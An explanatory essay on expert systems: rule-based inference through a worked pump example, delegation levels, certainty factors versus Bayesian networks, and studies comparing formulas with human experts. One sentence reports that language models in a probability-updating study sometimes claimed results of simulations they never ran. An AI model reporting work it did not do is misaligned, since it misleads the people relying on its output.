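# Expert systems and when encoded expert knowledge should replace human judgement in emergencies

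## What is an expert system, and what does it mean to let one decide?

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions by applying explicitly written knowledge from human specialists to the facts of a case. For example, a specialist in infections explains which laboratory findings point to which bacterium, programmers write the explanation down as rules, and the program applies those rules to patients the specialist has never met. *How Can Air Force Civil Engineers Use Expert Systems?* (Hazen, 1988), a master's thesis that surveys the builders' handbooks of the time, quotes a definition from Donald Waterman's *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986). That definition adds that the program should perform at a high level "in a narrow problem area", and the narrowness matters at least as much as the performance.

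The program has two main parts. The knowledge base stores the rules and facts. The inference engine applies the rules to the facts and adds whatever follows from them. Builders kept the two apart on purpose: an engineer can correct a rule about pumps without touching the engine, and in principle the same engine will run on rules about pumps or about pneumonia. (Buyers of ready-made engines later complained that an engine which had worked well in one field often fitted the next one badly.)

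### Five rules for a failing pump

In this invented example, a pump supplies cooling water to a machine, and a specialist has given the following rules, with pressures measured from vacuum.

1. If the motor is running and the outlet pressure is below 4 bar, then the pump is losing pressure.
2. If the pump is losing pressure and the inlet pressure is below 0.5 bar, then too little water is reaching the inlet.
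3. If the pump is losing pressure, the inlet pressure is normal and the flow is above normal, then a pipe has burst downstream.
4. If too little water is reaching the inlet and the motor current is unsteady, then the pump is cavitating (vapour bubbles form in the water and collapse against the blades, which wears them away).
5. If the pump is cavitating and a standby pump is ready, then start the standby pump and stop this one.

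Suppose the sensors show a running motor, an outlet pressure of 2.8 bar, an inlet pressure of 0.3 bar, low flow, an unsteady motor current and a standby pump ready to start. In each cycle, the inference engine finds the rules whose conditions match the known facts, picks one and applies it. At first only rule 1 matches, because every other rule needs a conclusion that the engine hasn't reached yet. Rule 1 adds the fact that the pump is losing pressure. Rule 2 now matches, but rule 3 doesn't, because the inlet pressure is low. Rule 2 adds the fact that the inlet is short of water, rule 4 adds cavitation, and rule 5 gives the action. Reasoning from readings to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining.

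Backward chaining starts with a possible conclusion. Suppose an operator hears a rattle and suspects cavitation. The engine looks for a rule that concludes cavitation and finds rule 4, which requires a shortage at the inlet and an unsteady current. The shortage depends on rule 2, which depends on rule 1. Checking for cavitation therefore requires four readings: motor state, outlet pressure, inlet pressure and motor current. The engine does not need the flow reading, which is irrelevant here. If one of the four is missing, the program can prompt the operator for it and, on request, display the rule that requires it. Many systems also gave each rule a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its evidence supports its conclusion.

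None of these rules mentions where the standby pump gets its water. If both pumps draw through the same clogged strainer, rule 5 will start a second pump that also gets too little water. A fitter who knows the pipework would see this at once, but the program cannot infer it by chaining the five rules. A program's scope is the set of situations for which its builders wrote and tested the rules, and a simple inference engine like this one gives no signal when a case falls outside that scope.

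### Getting the knowledge out of the specialist

Builders called the work of turning a specialist's knowledge into rules "knowledge acquisition", and it became the most frequently cited weakness of the approach. A knowledge engineer interviews the specialist, identifies the key concepts, turns them into rules, and runs test cases through a prototype. In one scheme Hazen describes, the specialist supplies four or five typical cases and the two work through them together. The engineer may well then discard the first prototype and redesign it. Atypical cases are added later to find where the rules fail. A small system of the period had 100 to 500 rules, and a large one had 2,000 or more.

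The first bottleneck was the specialist's time. Prerau (1985), in *Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System*, drew up a checklist during a project at GTE Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company. One note in the checklist, as Hazen reprints it, is that the best specialists in the most important areas are usually the ones a company can least spare. The specialist must also be able to explain their reasoning, which is a different skill from the reasoning itself. Because specialists disagree, Prerau advised taking the knowledge for each part of the task mainly from one person, or at least giving one person the last word. This makes the rules consistent but not necessarily correct.

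Hazen's own interviews illustrate how uncertain the knowledge behind an expert system could be. He interviewed eight experienced Air Force civil engineers, who suggested 21 ideas for expert systems, and he screened each idea with yes-or-no questions. He got enough "maybe" answers to recommend that future interviewers use percentage scales for some of the questions. Three engineers proposed the same program, one to help settle aircraft and crews at a bare airfield, but one of them doubted that experts would agree on the solutions or that the task was well understood. Hazen concluded that trying to write the expertise down might be worth as much as the program itself.

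### From Dendral to business rules

Earlier research in artificial intelligence had looked for general methods of problem solving, but from about 1965 Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University relied on detailed knowledge of one field. Its Dendral program identified unknown organic molecules, and in the 1970s Mycin diagnosed infectious diseases. Researchers then took the medical rules out of Mycin and offered the remaining engine, EMYCIN, to others who could add their own rules. Companies sold such empty "shells" throughout the boom of the 1980s, when two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies reportedly used the technology. Some of the results were impressive. A program working from logic designers' rules generated 93% of the logic gates in the processor of the VAX 9000 computer. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the excitement with case studies of actual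 projects and found the expectations unrealistic. Prerau had already said in his checklist that managers should understand that few expert systems had so far become working programs with a major industrial payoff.

The term "expert system" mostly dropped out of use in the 1990s. One account is that the programs failed to deliver what their sellers had promised. Another is that they succeeded so well that programmers came to see rule engines as one ordinary tool among many. Both accounts can be true, and the second explains where the technique is now. Large business software suppliers such as SAP and Oracle built rule engines into their products, and companies use them to write down policies that change often and that people need to be able to read. The technique is now usually called "business rules" or a "rule-based system".

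### Two things an expert system is not

A protection system is equipment that acts automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, such as a pressure switch that stops the pump whenever the outlet falls below 4 bar. Other examples are the automatic shutdown (or "trip") of a nuclear reactor and the relay that disconnects a line when its voltage is too high. The pressure switch encodes some expertise, because an engineer used their knowledge to choose the limit, but it stops the pump without diagnosing whether a strainer is clogged or a pipe has burst. An expert system combines several readings through intermediate conclusions and can recommend different actions for different causes, so it can also be wrong in many more ways. The difference is one of degree, since rule 1 wired directly to a breaker would be a pressure switch.

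A model that learns from data gets its knowledge from examples instead of written rules. To build one for the pump, engineers would collect records of past failures, each labelled with its cause, and a training procedure would adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels. The finished model would contain no written version of rule 2 that someone could read. Language models are also of this kind, and learn from very large amounts of text. Written rules have an apparent advantage for rare emergencies, because a specialist can write a rule for an accident that has never happened at the plant, while a learning procedure needs examples, real or simulated. That advantage may be weak if the specialist is guessing.

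Stephen Cross, an Air Force officer whom Hazen consulted on artificial intelligence, said that builders of expert systems depend on cases somebody has already solved, and that an expert system will not help with a problem no expert can solve.

### Degrees of delegation

When the engine in the pump example reaches rule 5, the program could either print the instruction on a screen or switch the pumps over itself. The rules and the reasoning are the same in both cases, but people have given the program more authority in the second.

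An adviser is a program that recommends an action, which a person must then carry out or approve. Delegation means giving a program the authority to act, with or without a chance for a person to stop it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) includes a ten-step scale of automation in the *Automation* chapter of its human factors design standard (2003). The lowest step is no assistance, and the other nine fall into three degrees.

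| Degree | Steps on the scale | What happens at rule 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Offers all the options; narrows them to a few; suggests one; acts once a person approves | The screen recommends the standby pump, and an operator starts it or approves the start |
| Acts unless vetoed | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A countdown runs, and the pumps switch over unless the operator cancels |
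| Acts alone | Acts and then informs the user; informs only on request; informs only if the program determines that it should; acts with no human part | The pumps switch over, and the operator may or may not hear of it |

The middle degree, a veto, can give the operator less control than it appears to, because the program goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. If the countdown lasts twenty seconds and an operator needs two minutes to check the inlet, the program is in practice acting alone.

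A single scale also doesn't show which part of the job the program does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The pump program might read its sensors and diagnose the fault with no human help, yet leave the choice of action entirely to the operator. They would choose the levels first by how an arrangement affects the performance of the people involved, and then by the reliability of the automation and the severity of the consequences. Critics still object that on any such scale more automation means less human control, when a design might offer a lot of both.

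The FAA standard gives a firmer rule. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action, while high levels of automation suit tasks with relatively little of either. Read literally, this limits expert systems to giving advice in emergencies, which are risky and usually uncertain. The rule is a sensible default, but it does not mention time and assumes that someone is present and able to judge the suggestion.

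### When the early builders thought one worth building

Waterman's test, as Hazen sets it out, was that an expert system should be possible, justified and appropriate. It is possible only if genuine experts exist, agree on solutions and can explain their methods. The task must also require reasoning rather than sensory or physical skill, must not require common sense, and must be neither very hard nor poorly understood. The system is justified if any one of these conditions holds: the payoff is high, expertise is being lost, expertise is scarce, many places need the expertise at once, or the surroundings are hostile and a machine can be put at risk instead of a person. It is appropriate if the task can be solved with rules of thumb, has a manageable size and practical value, and is hard enough to be worth the effort. Waterman considered the method in some sense a last resort, for problems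 that mathematics or a clever algorithm could not solve.

Emergencies fit the list of justifications well. The one specialist who understands a failure may be asleep in another city, and the site may be full of smoke or radiation. Emergencies fit Prerau's checklist much less well. Prerau wanted a task that takes an expert between a few minutes and a few hours, tolerates some wrong results, has test cases available, and makes no heavy demands for real-time response. An emergency may meet none of these criteria. However, Prerau was advising companies on how to pick a project likely to succeed. He accepted that real-time systems were possible, but objected that building them would divert effort from acquiring knowledge.

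Both lists concern whether to build the program at all, which leaves open whether it should act alone. Hostile surroundings are a good reason to put a program where people can't go, but it could still send its recommendation to an operator at a safe distance. Scarce expertise makes the decision harder. If nobody on site understands the pump, the person asked to approve rule 5 has no basis for refusing, and the approval adds delay without adding much of a check, although that person might know about the shared strainer.

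Waterman thought human judgement should temper a program's advice, because common sense includes knowing what one does not know, which builders could not easily write into rules. Specialists convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in 1988 took a similar position on nuclear plants. Their report, *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), rules out letting expert systems fully replace people or take precedence over them, although it records a small group of rule-based programs that already controlled industrial processes directly.

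Prerau warned prospective users that an expert system would probably be no better than "a limited version of the expert". If that is right, the specialist should decide whenever they are present, have time and can think clearly. Delegating to the system can be justified only when one of those conditions fails, and then it depends on how the system compares with whoever is at the controls.

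## How does an expert system decide when the evidence is uncertain?

The rules for the failing pump treated every conclusion as certain once the readings matched, but specialists are rarely so sure. When the builders of Mycin began interviewing physicians about infections, the physicians said that a finding "suggests" an organism or "lends credence to" it. The builders needed a way to put this into rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the project, describes how they first tried ordinary probabilities and then devised their own scheme, which some of them liked because physicians had to give only one number per rule.

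### Certainty factors

That number, the certainty factor, runs from −1 to 1 and states how far the evidence in a rule should change belief in its conclusion. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the conclusion, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it has no bearing. When two rules with positive factors support the same conclusion, the inference engine combines them like this:

CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

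Suppose the pump specialist gives a certainty factor of 0.6 to a rule that an unsteady motor current points to cavitation, and 0.5 to a rule that a rattle does. The unsteady current alone gives cavitation a factor of 0.6, which is 0.4 short of certainty. The rattle adds half of that 0.4, so the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The result is the same if the rattle is counted first. Along a chain of rules the engine multiplies the factors, so a rule with a factor of 0.9 leading from cavitation to blade damage would give blade damage a factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Mycin also ignored any condition whose factor did not exceed 0.2, mainly to spare the user pointless questions.

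The builders changed the scheme as they found faults in it. At first Mycin added up the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine rules in favour could raise the support to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 then cut it to 0.199, just under the cut-off. A later formula by Bill van Melle, a member of the team, gives about 0.99 for the same evidence. The team had defined the factor in terms of probabilities but could not derive exact formulas for combining evidence from that definition, so they settled for ones whose properties seemed sensible.

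### What a factor of 0.8 means

Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, proved that any scheme which combines changes in belief consistently, one rule at a time, is equivalent to using likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio L is the probability of seeing the evidence if the fault is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the fault is absent. If cavitating pumps rattle twice as often as other pumps, a rattle has a likelihood ratio of 2. In Mycin's own formula, a positive certainty factor equals (L − 1)/L. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (1992) treats this formula in full.

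In the pump example, 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the ratios of independent pieces of evidence, which gives 5. A ratio of 5 corresponds to (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, the same result as Mycin's formula. The two methods also agree for other values. Since 1 − CF equals 1/L, multiplying the ratios also multiplies the gaps to certainty (here 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), which is Mycin's formula rearranged.

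So a factor of 0.8 means that the evidence has multiplied the odds of the fault by 5, not that the fault is 80% likely. The probability also depends on how common the fault was before the evidence was considered. If 1% of pumps in this condition are cavitating, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 5 to 99, a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%. An operator who reads "cavitation: 0.8" as 80% overestimates the probability by a factor of nearly seventeen. If half of the pumps were cavitating, the same factor would give a probability of 83%.

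Certainty factors can also rank the candidates in the wrong order. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams's 1976 critique, compares a hypothesis whose probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 with another that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Mycin originally defined the factor as the share of the gap between the starting probability and certainty that the evidence closes, so the first hypothesis gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.75, even though the first is still more probable. Mycin's builders replied that ignoring the starting probabilities does little harm for their main question, which organism is causing the infection, because there are many candidates and each starts out improbable. They conceded that the program used the same factors for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must start at 50% or more.

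Part of the problem was how the builders asked for the numbers. Early versions of Mycin typically asked, "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?", and a physician could easily answer with an overall probability instead of a change in belief. Heckerman proposed asking the specialist to imagine that the fault is as likely as not, then say how likely it becomes once they know this one piece of evidence. An answer of 71% gives odds of 2.5 to 1, and therefore a ratio of 2.5.

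### Alarms that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among pumps that have the fault and among pumps that don't. Suppose five alarms all take their reading from one pressure transmitter, and the specialist has given each a ratio of 2.5. The program multiplies the five ratios to get about 98, which raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 50%. But the five alarms carry no more information than one of them, so the probability should be about 2.5%. Heckerman gives an example from the Chernobyl disaster, where radio, television and newspapers all reported thousands of deaths. If the three reports come from one source, they should count roughly once, but certainty factors combine them as if they were independent.

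This condition is hard to meet because "not cavitating" covers both healthy pumps and pumps with a burst pipe downstream. Among these pumps, a low outlet pressure makes a burst pipe more likely, which makes a high flow more likely, so the two readings are linked even if neither affects the other. Heckerman concludes that the condition is essentially impossible to satisfy once there are more than two possible causes.

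Mycin nevertheless performed well when assessors compared it with physicians. Adams thought this was because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Two members of the team, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, ran ten meningitis cases with the certainty factors rounded more and more coarsely. When they allowed only the sizes 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. The team attributed this to the fact that a single drug covers many organisms. Ten cases is a small test, and I would not expect the choice of remedy for machinery to depend so little on the diagnosis, since switching pumps may cure cavitation but does nothing for a burst pipe.

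### Bayesian networks and what they cost

A Bayesian network shows which pieces of evidence share a cause. It is a diagram in which each uncertain fact is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the approach for artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and in 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an efficient method for calculating exact probabilities in these networks.

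Heckerman's example is a burglar alarm. Mr Holmes gets a phone call from his neighbour Watson, a practical joker, who claims to hear the alarm at Holmes's house. A more reliable neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, then reports it too. Holmes also knows that an earthquake can set the alarm off, and that the radio would report one. With certainty factors, the two calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.94. In the network, Holmes puts the chance of a burglary at 1 in 10,000 before any calls, and his other numbers raise it to only about 16 in 10,000 after both. Under both methods the calls multiply the odds of a burglary by about 16, but only the network takes into account how unlikely a burglary was before the calls.

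The radio then reports an earthquake. This makes it more likely that the alarm really sounded, so a rule leading from "alarm" to "burglary" would raise the belief in a burglary. In the network, the probability of a burglary falls from 0.16% to about 0.06%, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries would not fix the rule-based version, since without any phone calls an earthquake has no bearing on whether there was a burglary. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, by Heckerman and Edward Shortliffe, concluded that networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped invent.

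The drawback is that the network needs more numbers than the rules. For Holmes's case, including the earthquake, the rules need five certainty factors and the network needs twelve probabilities. Twelve is still far fewer than the 63 needed to describe six yes-or-no facts with no assumptions about which affect which. But the tables grow quickly, and an alarm with ten possible direct causes needs 1,024 entries unless the builders assume a simpler pattern. Some entries are also hard to estimate, such as the probability that Watson calls when no alarm has sounded, which Holmes puts at 0.4.

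On the other hand, the numbers the network requires are easier for specialists to give. Physicians would rather estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how often the symptom indicates the disease, because the second figure depends on how common the disease is. People also find it easier to say which facts are independent than to put probabilities on them. Specialists can still disagree about the numbers. A Stanford physician warned the Mycin team that even if Stanford's experts settled on a set, experts on the East Coast would probably dispute it.

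### Asking a language model for the numbers

Because specialists are expensive, researchers have recently tried to get the probabilities from language models instead. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave several models the diagrams and node descriptions from eighty published networks and had them fill in the probability tables. Most of the models came closer to the published values than a table of equal probabilities did. But that is a weak baseline, and because the networks were public, some of them may have been in the models' training data.

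The estimates were more useful when combined with a little data. Nafar and colleagues treated each estimate as a number of imaginary observations and added the real ones. For example, if a model estimates a 20% chance that a pump will fail and the builders count that as ten observations, it adds two failures in ten. If three of ten real pumps have failed, the combined estimate is (2 + 3)/(10 + 10) = 25%. On nine classification tasks with only ten real samples each, this method raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network. With the full data, the gain was 0.01. Of the few networks with four- or five-valued nodes, the models failed to beat the simple baselines consistently on only one, which predicts dust explosions in industrial plants. A single network is weak evidence, but this one is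 the closest to an emergency. The researchers advise treating such numbers only as initial estimates in healthcare and industrial engineering.

Other results conflict on whether language models' stated uncertainty is well calibrated. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for population statistics with ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges missed it far too often. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but extra reasoning brought no consistent improvement. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) ran language models through a structured procedure designed for panels of human experts, and reports well-calibrated estimates on three benchmarks and three reproduced expert studies. The difference may be due to the procedure or the questions. *ANCHOR* (2026) addresses the problem of shared causes by adding hidden nodes to a network to represent links between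 pieces of evidence. A language model again supplies the probabilities.

Calculation is a separate skill from estimation, and the models do better at it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of related events. When they asked in separate chats, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule tested. Within one chat, the contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4. They then gave models all the probabilities for an invented scientific world and asked them to update on experimental results. The models did badly without step-by-step reasoning. With it, the best were close to exact on simple problems, but on hard ones they sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. Gemini's errors nearly vanished once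 it could write and run code. Because this test supplied every probability, it did not measure whether a model could have estimated them. An ordinary Bayesian network program would have done the same calculations reliably.

### When to act

A probability of 4.8% does not settle whether to switch the pumps over. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability of the fault, C_false the cost of acting when there is no fault (a spurious action), and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

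p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The program should then switch the pumps at a probability of 4.8%, even though about 20 of every 21 such switches will be unnecessary. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the program should not switch the pumps.

This simple version assumes that the action always works. If switching over prevents only a quarter of the loss, the program should count only that quarter as the loss from a miss, and the threshold rises to about 7.4%, which reverses the decision. The simple version also leaves out the option of waiting for another reading, which is often the best choice when there is time.

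An expert system can't decide when to act by using a fixed cut-off on certainty factors, like Mycin's 0.2, because the evidence needed depends on how probable the fault was to begin with. With the 50-to-1 costs and a starting probability of 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 2 justifies acting, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.5. For a fault that starts at 1 in 10,000, the ratio must reach about 200, a certainty factor of 0.995.

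Mycin's builders accounted for how bad an error would be by adjusting the certainty factors themselves. One rule suggested *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns and left out several other organisms that could also be responsible, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The builders acknowledged the criticism that this mixed probability and severity in a single number. The rule may well have led to good treatment, but nobody could tell how much each had contributed to its factor. If a better antibiotic arrived, someone would have to re-estimate the whole factor. Keeping probability and severity separate lets engineers revise one without changing the other, and lets managers argue openly about whether a miss really is 50 times worse. The designers of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X weighed probabilities against how bad each outcome would be in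 advance and stored the results in decision tables.

### What the model leaves out

All of these calculations take the list of possible causes as given. The model can still allow for some ignorance. Holmes doesn't know every reason why a burglary might fail to set off his alarm, such as a flat battery or a cut wire, but he can cover them all by saying that the alarm sounds in 95% of burglaries. If nobody thought of the clogged strainer that feeds both pumps, however, the model has no node or probability for it, and the calculation leaves out the harm of starting a second pump on the same blocked supply.

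A network will still produce confident figures in such a case. Suppose it lists two causes, cavitation and a burst pipe, as equally likely, and the readings would occur in one in 1,000 cases of cavitation and one in 10,000 burst pipes. The network then reports cavitation at 91%, although the readings fit both causes badly, because the probabilities of the listed causes must add up to 100%. Engineers can have the program flag readings that are improbable under every listed cause. This is worth doing, but the flag can't distinguish a rare case of cavitation from a cause that nobody has described. To calculate the odds between them, the program would need the probability of the readings under the undescribed cause.

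Adding a node called "other" doesn't solve the problem of an incomplete list of causes, because someone still has to make up its numbers. An estimate of how often the list is incomplete has to come from outside the model, such as from a record of how often engineers took a pump apart and found a cause missing from the program. Certainty factors have a smaller version of the same problem. A factor of 0.2 might mean a weak link that the specialist knows well, or a link that the specialist is only 20% sure exists, and Mycin had no way of recording which.

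## Do written rules judge better than experts?

Written rules have judged better than experts in most studies that compared them, though often by a modest margin and on tasks unlike an emergency. The evidence comes mainly from psychology and medicine. Many of the rules studied are much simpler than an expert system, often just a formula that adds up a few scores.

One of the earliest comparisons concerned parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors that might predict whether an Illinois prisoner would offend again after release, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess scored each factor 0 or 1 and added them up. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess then compared the totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would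 keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the two psychiatrists, and 86% for the score. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists, and 51% for the score. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this study and about a dozen others in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared experts with formulas only on questions that had a short list of possible answers, and only when both worked from the same data. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he accepted that it might take a clinician to observe and record a patient's expression. But he concluded that once the evidence had been collected, a formula would combine it at least as well as a clinician would.

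Later reviews largely support him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. By Recht's count, the formula was clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, the two were about level in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. The comparison includes experts who consult colleagues, since Grove and Meehl count case conferences as part of the informal method in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. But nearly all of this research is about predicting people, so we can't tell from it how large the gap would be for a pump or a power grid, where physics makes some outcomes far more predictable for both formulas and experts.

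### Why adding up works so well

Formulas beat human judges even when their weights are crude, which is more surprising than when the weights are fitted to thousands of past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with several kinds of weighted sum. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

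| Prediction | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
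| Staff ratings of Oregon students, by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even the random weights beat the judges, provided that each factor counted in the right direction. (The judges in the two middle rows were students, so only the other two rows test people with a professional claim to expertise. The committee's 0.19 rests on just 23 applicants.)

Part of the explanation is that moderate errors in the weights change the result very little. Suppose two unrelated measurements, put on the same scale, both point to a fault, and the correct sum counts the second one double. An engineer who doubles the first instead will still produce scores that correlate 0.8 with the correct ones. Fitted weights, meanwhile, pick up chance patterns when the sample is small. According to Dawes, they need 15 to 20 past cases for every factor before they do better than equal weights.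 Fitted weights clearly did better in only one row of the table, the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 scores.

This is encouraging for rare emergencies, where nobody has hundreds of past cases. An engineer who knows that low inlet pressure and an unsteady current both point to cavitation, but not how strongly, already knows most of what a useful score requires. However, such a score only ranks cases and doesn't give the probability someone needs to weigh acting against waiting.

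Dawes thinks that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they observe. In a study he cites, specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features the specialists had recorded did.

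The formula mainly adds consistency. Suppose 100 pumps show identical readings and 70 of them are cavitating. A rule that always answers "cavitation" is right about 70 pumps. An expert who knows the proportion and labels 70 pumps as cavitating on instinct will, on average, be right about 49 of the cavitating pumps and 9 of the others, or 58 in all. The expert can expect to beat 70 only by telling the pumps apart using something that isn't in the readings. People vary their answers because of tiredness, the previous case or the order in which they read the file. When researchers built formulas to imitate 29 clinical psychologists, 26 of the formulas predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologists they imitated.

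Recht generalises the argument about the 100 pumps. If a rule and an expert see the same data and researchers score them on average success, a rule based on past frequencies wins almost by definition, as long as the future resembles the past. He therefore calls the contest rigged. That seems a little strong, since average success is often what a patient or a plant owner should care about. But an emergency may be unlike anything in the records, in which case the future doesn't resemble the past. A few hundred cases are also unlikely to include a single catastrophe, so their average is weak evidence of who would handle one better.

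### Two tests closer to an emergency

Doctors at the General Infirmary in Leeds ran one of the few comparisons on real emergency patients as they arrived. In 1971 they studied 304 people admitted with sudden abdominal pain. A registrar (a doctor in specialist training) examined each patient and recorded the findings, and a program used them to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses. The surgeons did not see the program's answer. Its most probable diagnosis was correct in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

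The program also missed fewer cases of appendicitis and raised fewer false alarms than the senior doctors, so it was not just trading one kind of error for the other. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases, while the doctors recognised 75. It wrongly suspected appendicitis in 6 patients with no serious cause for their pain, while the doctors did so in 27.

Eight of the program's errors were inevitable because the patients had conditions that were not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a ruptured blood clot on the spleen. These patients needed urgent surgery, and the senior doctors diagnosed only one of the eight correctly. Eight cases is very few, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts will succeed in cases that a program's rules don't cover.

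The Leeds program took its probabilities from the records of earlier patients, so it was closer to Meehl's formulas than to an expert system. Mycin, whose rules came from specialists, is a more direct test. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know the program's rules for meningitis chose ten difficult cases of the disease. Mycin, five specialists from Stanford, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

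| Prescriber | Judgements of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

Mycin came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two judgements out of 80. Yu and colleagues' statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed from one another, which is to be expected because one of them was a student. The safest reading is that Mycin prescribed about as well as the specialists on these cases. The specialists also disagreed a good deal among themselves. In one case, four of the judges chose penicillin, as Mycin had, and the other four considered penicillin alone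 unacceptable.

Five of the seven missed infections came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, in which one clue was a week of headache and other symptoms before admission. Yu and colleagues point out that once a rare disease is in the knowledge base, the program cannot forget to consider it. This is an advantage in rare emergencies, because a tired person can forget.

Neither trial put anyone under the pressure of a real control room. The Stanford prescribers had no time limit and could consult any textbook. The surgeons in Leeds worked on an emergency ward, but a diagnosis there could develop over hours. In both trials, a trained person had already examined the patient and put the findings into terms the program could use. Time pressure might widen the program's lead, since a crisis doesn't affect its calculations, or eliminate it if nobody has time to enter the findings.

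### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table. Like the broken leg, the clogged strainer that feeds both pumps is a decisive fact missing from the rules.

Meehl accepted that experts can notice such things, but he thought we should count how often they are right when they do, because people also see broken legs where there are none. When there are only two possible answers, overruling a rule improves average accuracy only if the rule would have been wrong in more than half of the cases where the expert steps in. If the rule is right 90% of the time, the odds that it is wrong start at 1 to 9, so the expert's reason for overruling it must be more than nine times as likely to occur when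 the rule is wrong as when it is right. An actual broken leg easily meets that standard, but a feeling that this patient is somehow different may not.

When one kind of error does much more harm than the other, an expert can be wrong in most of their interventions and still be worth having. For example, ignoring a real exception might destroy the plant, while overruling the rule needlessly might lose only an hour's production. This is the best argument for keeping a person involved in an emergency, and studies that count correct answers can't refute it. But it applies only if the person can see the exception in time. It also favours overrides that do little harm if they are wrong, such as ordering a shutdown the rule doesn't require, over much riskier ones, such as cancelling a shutdown that seems unnecessary.

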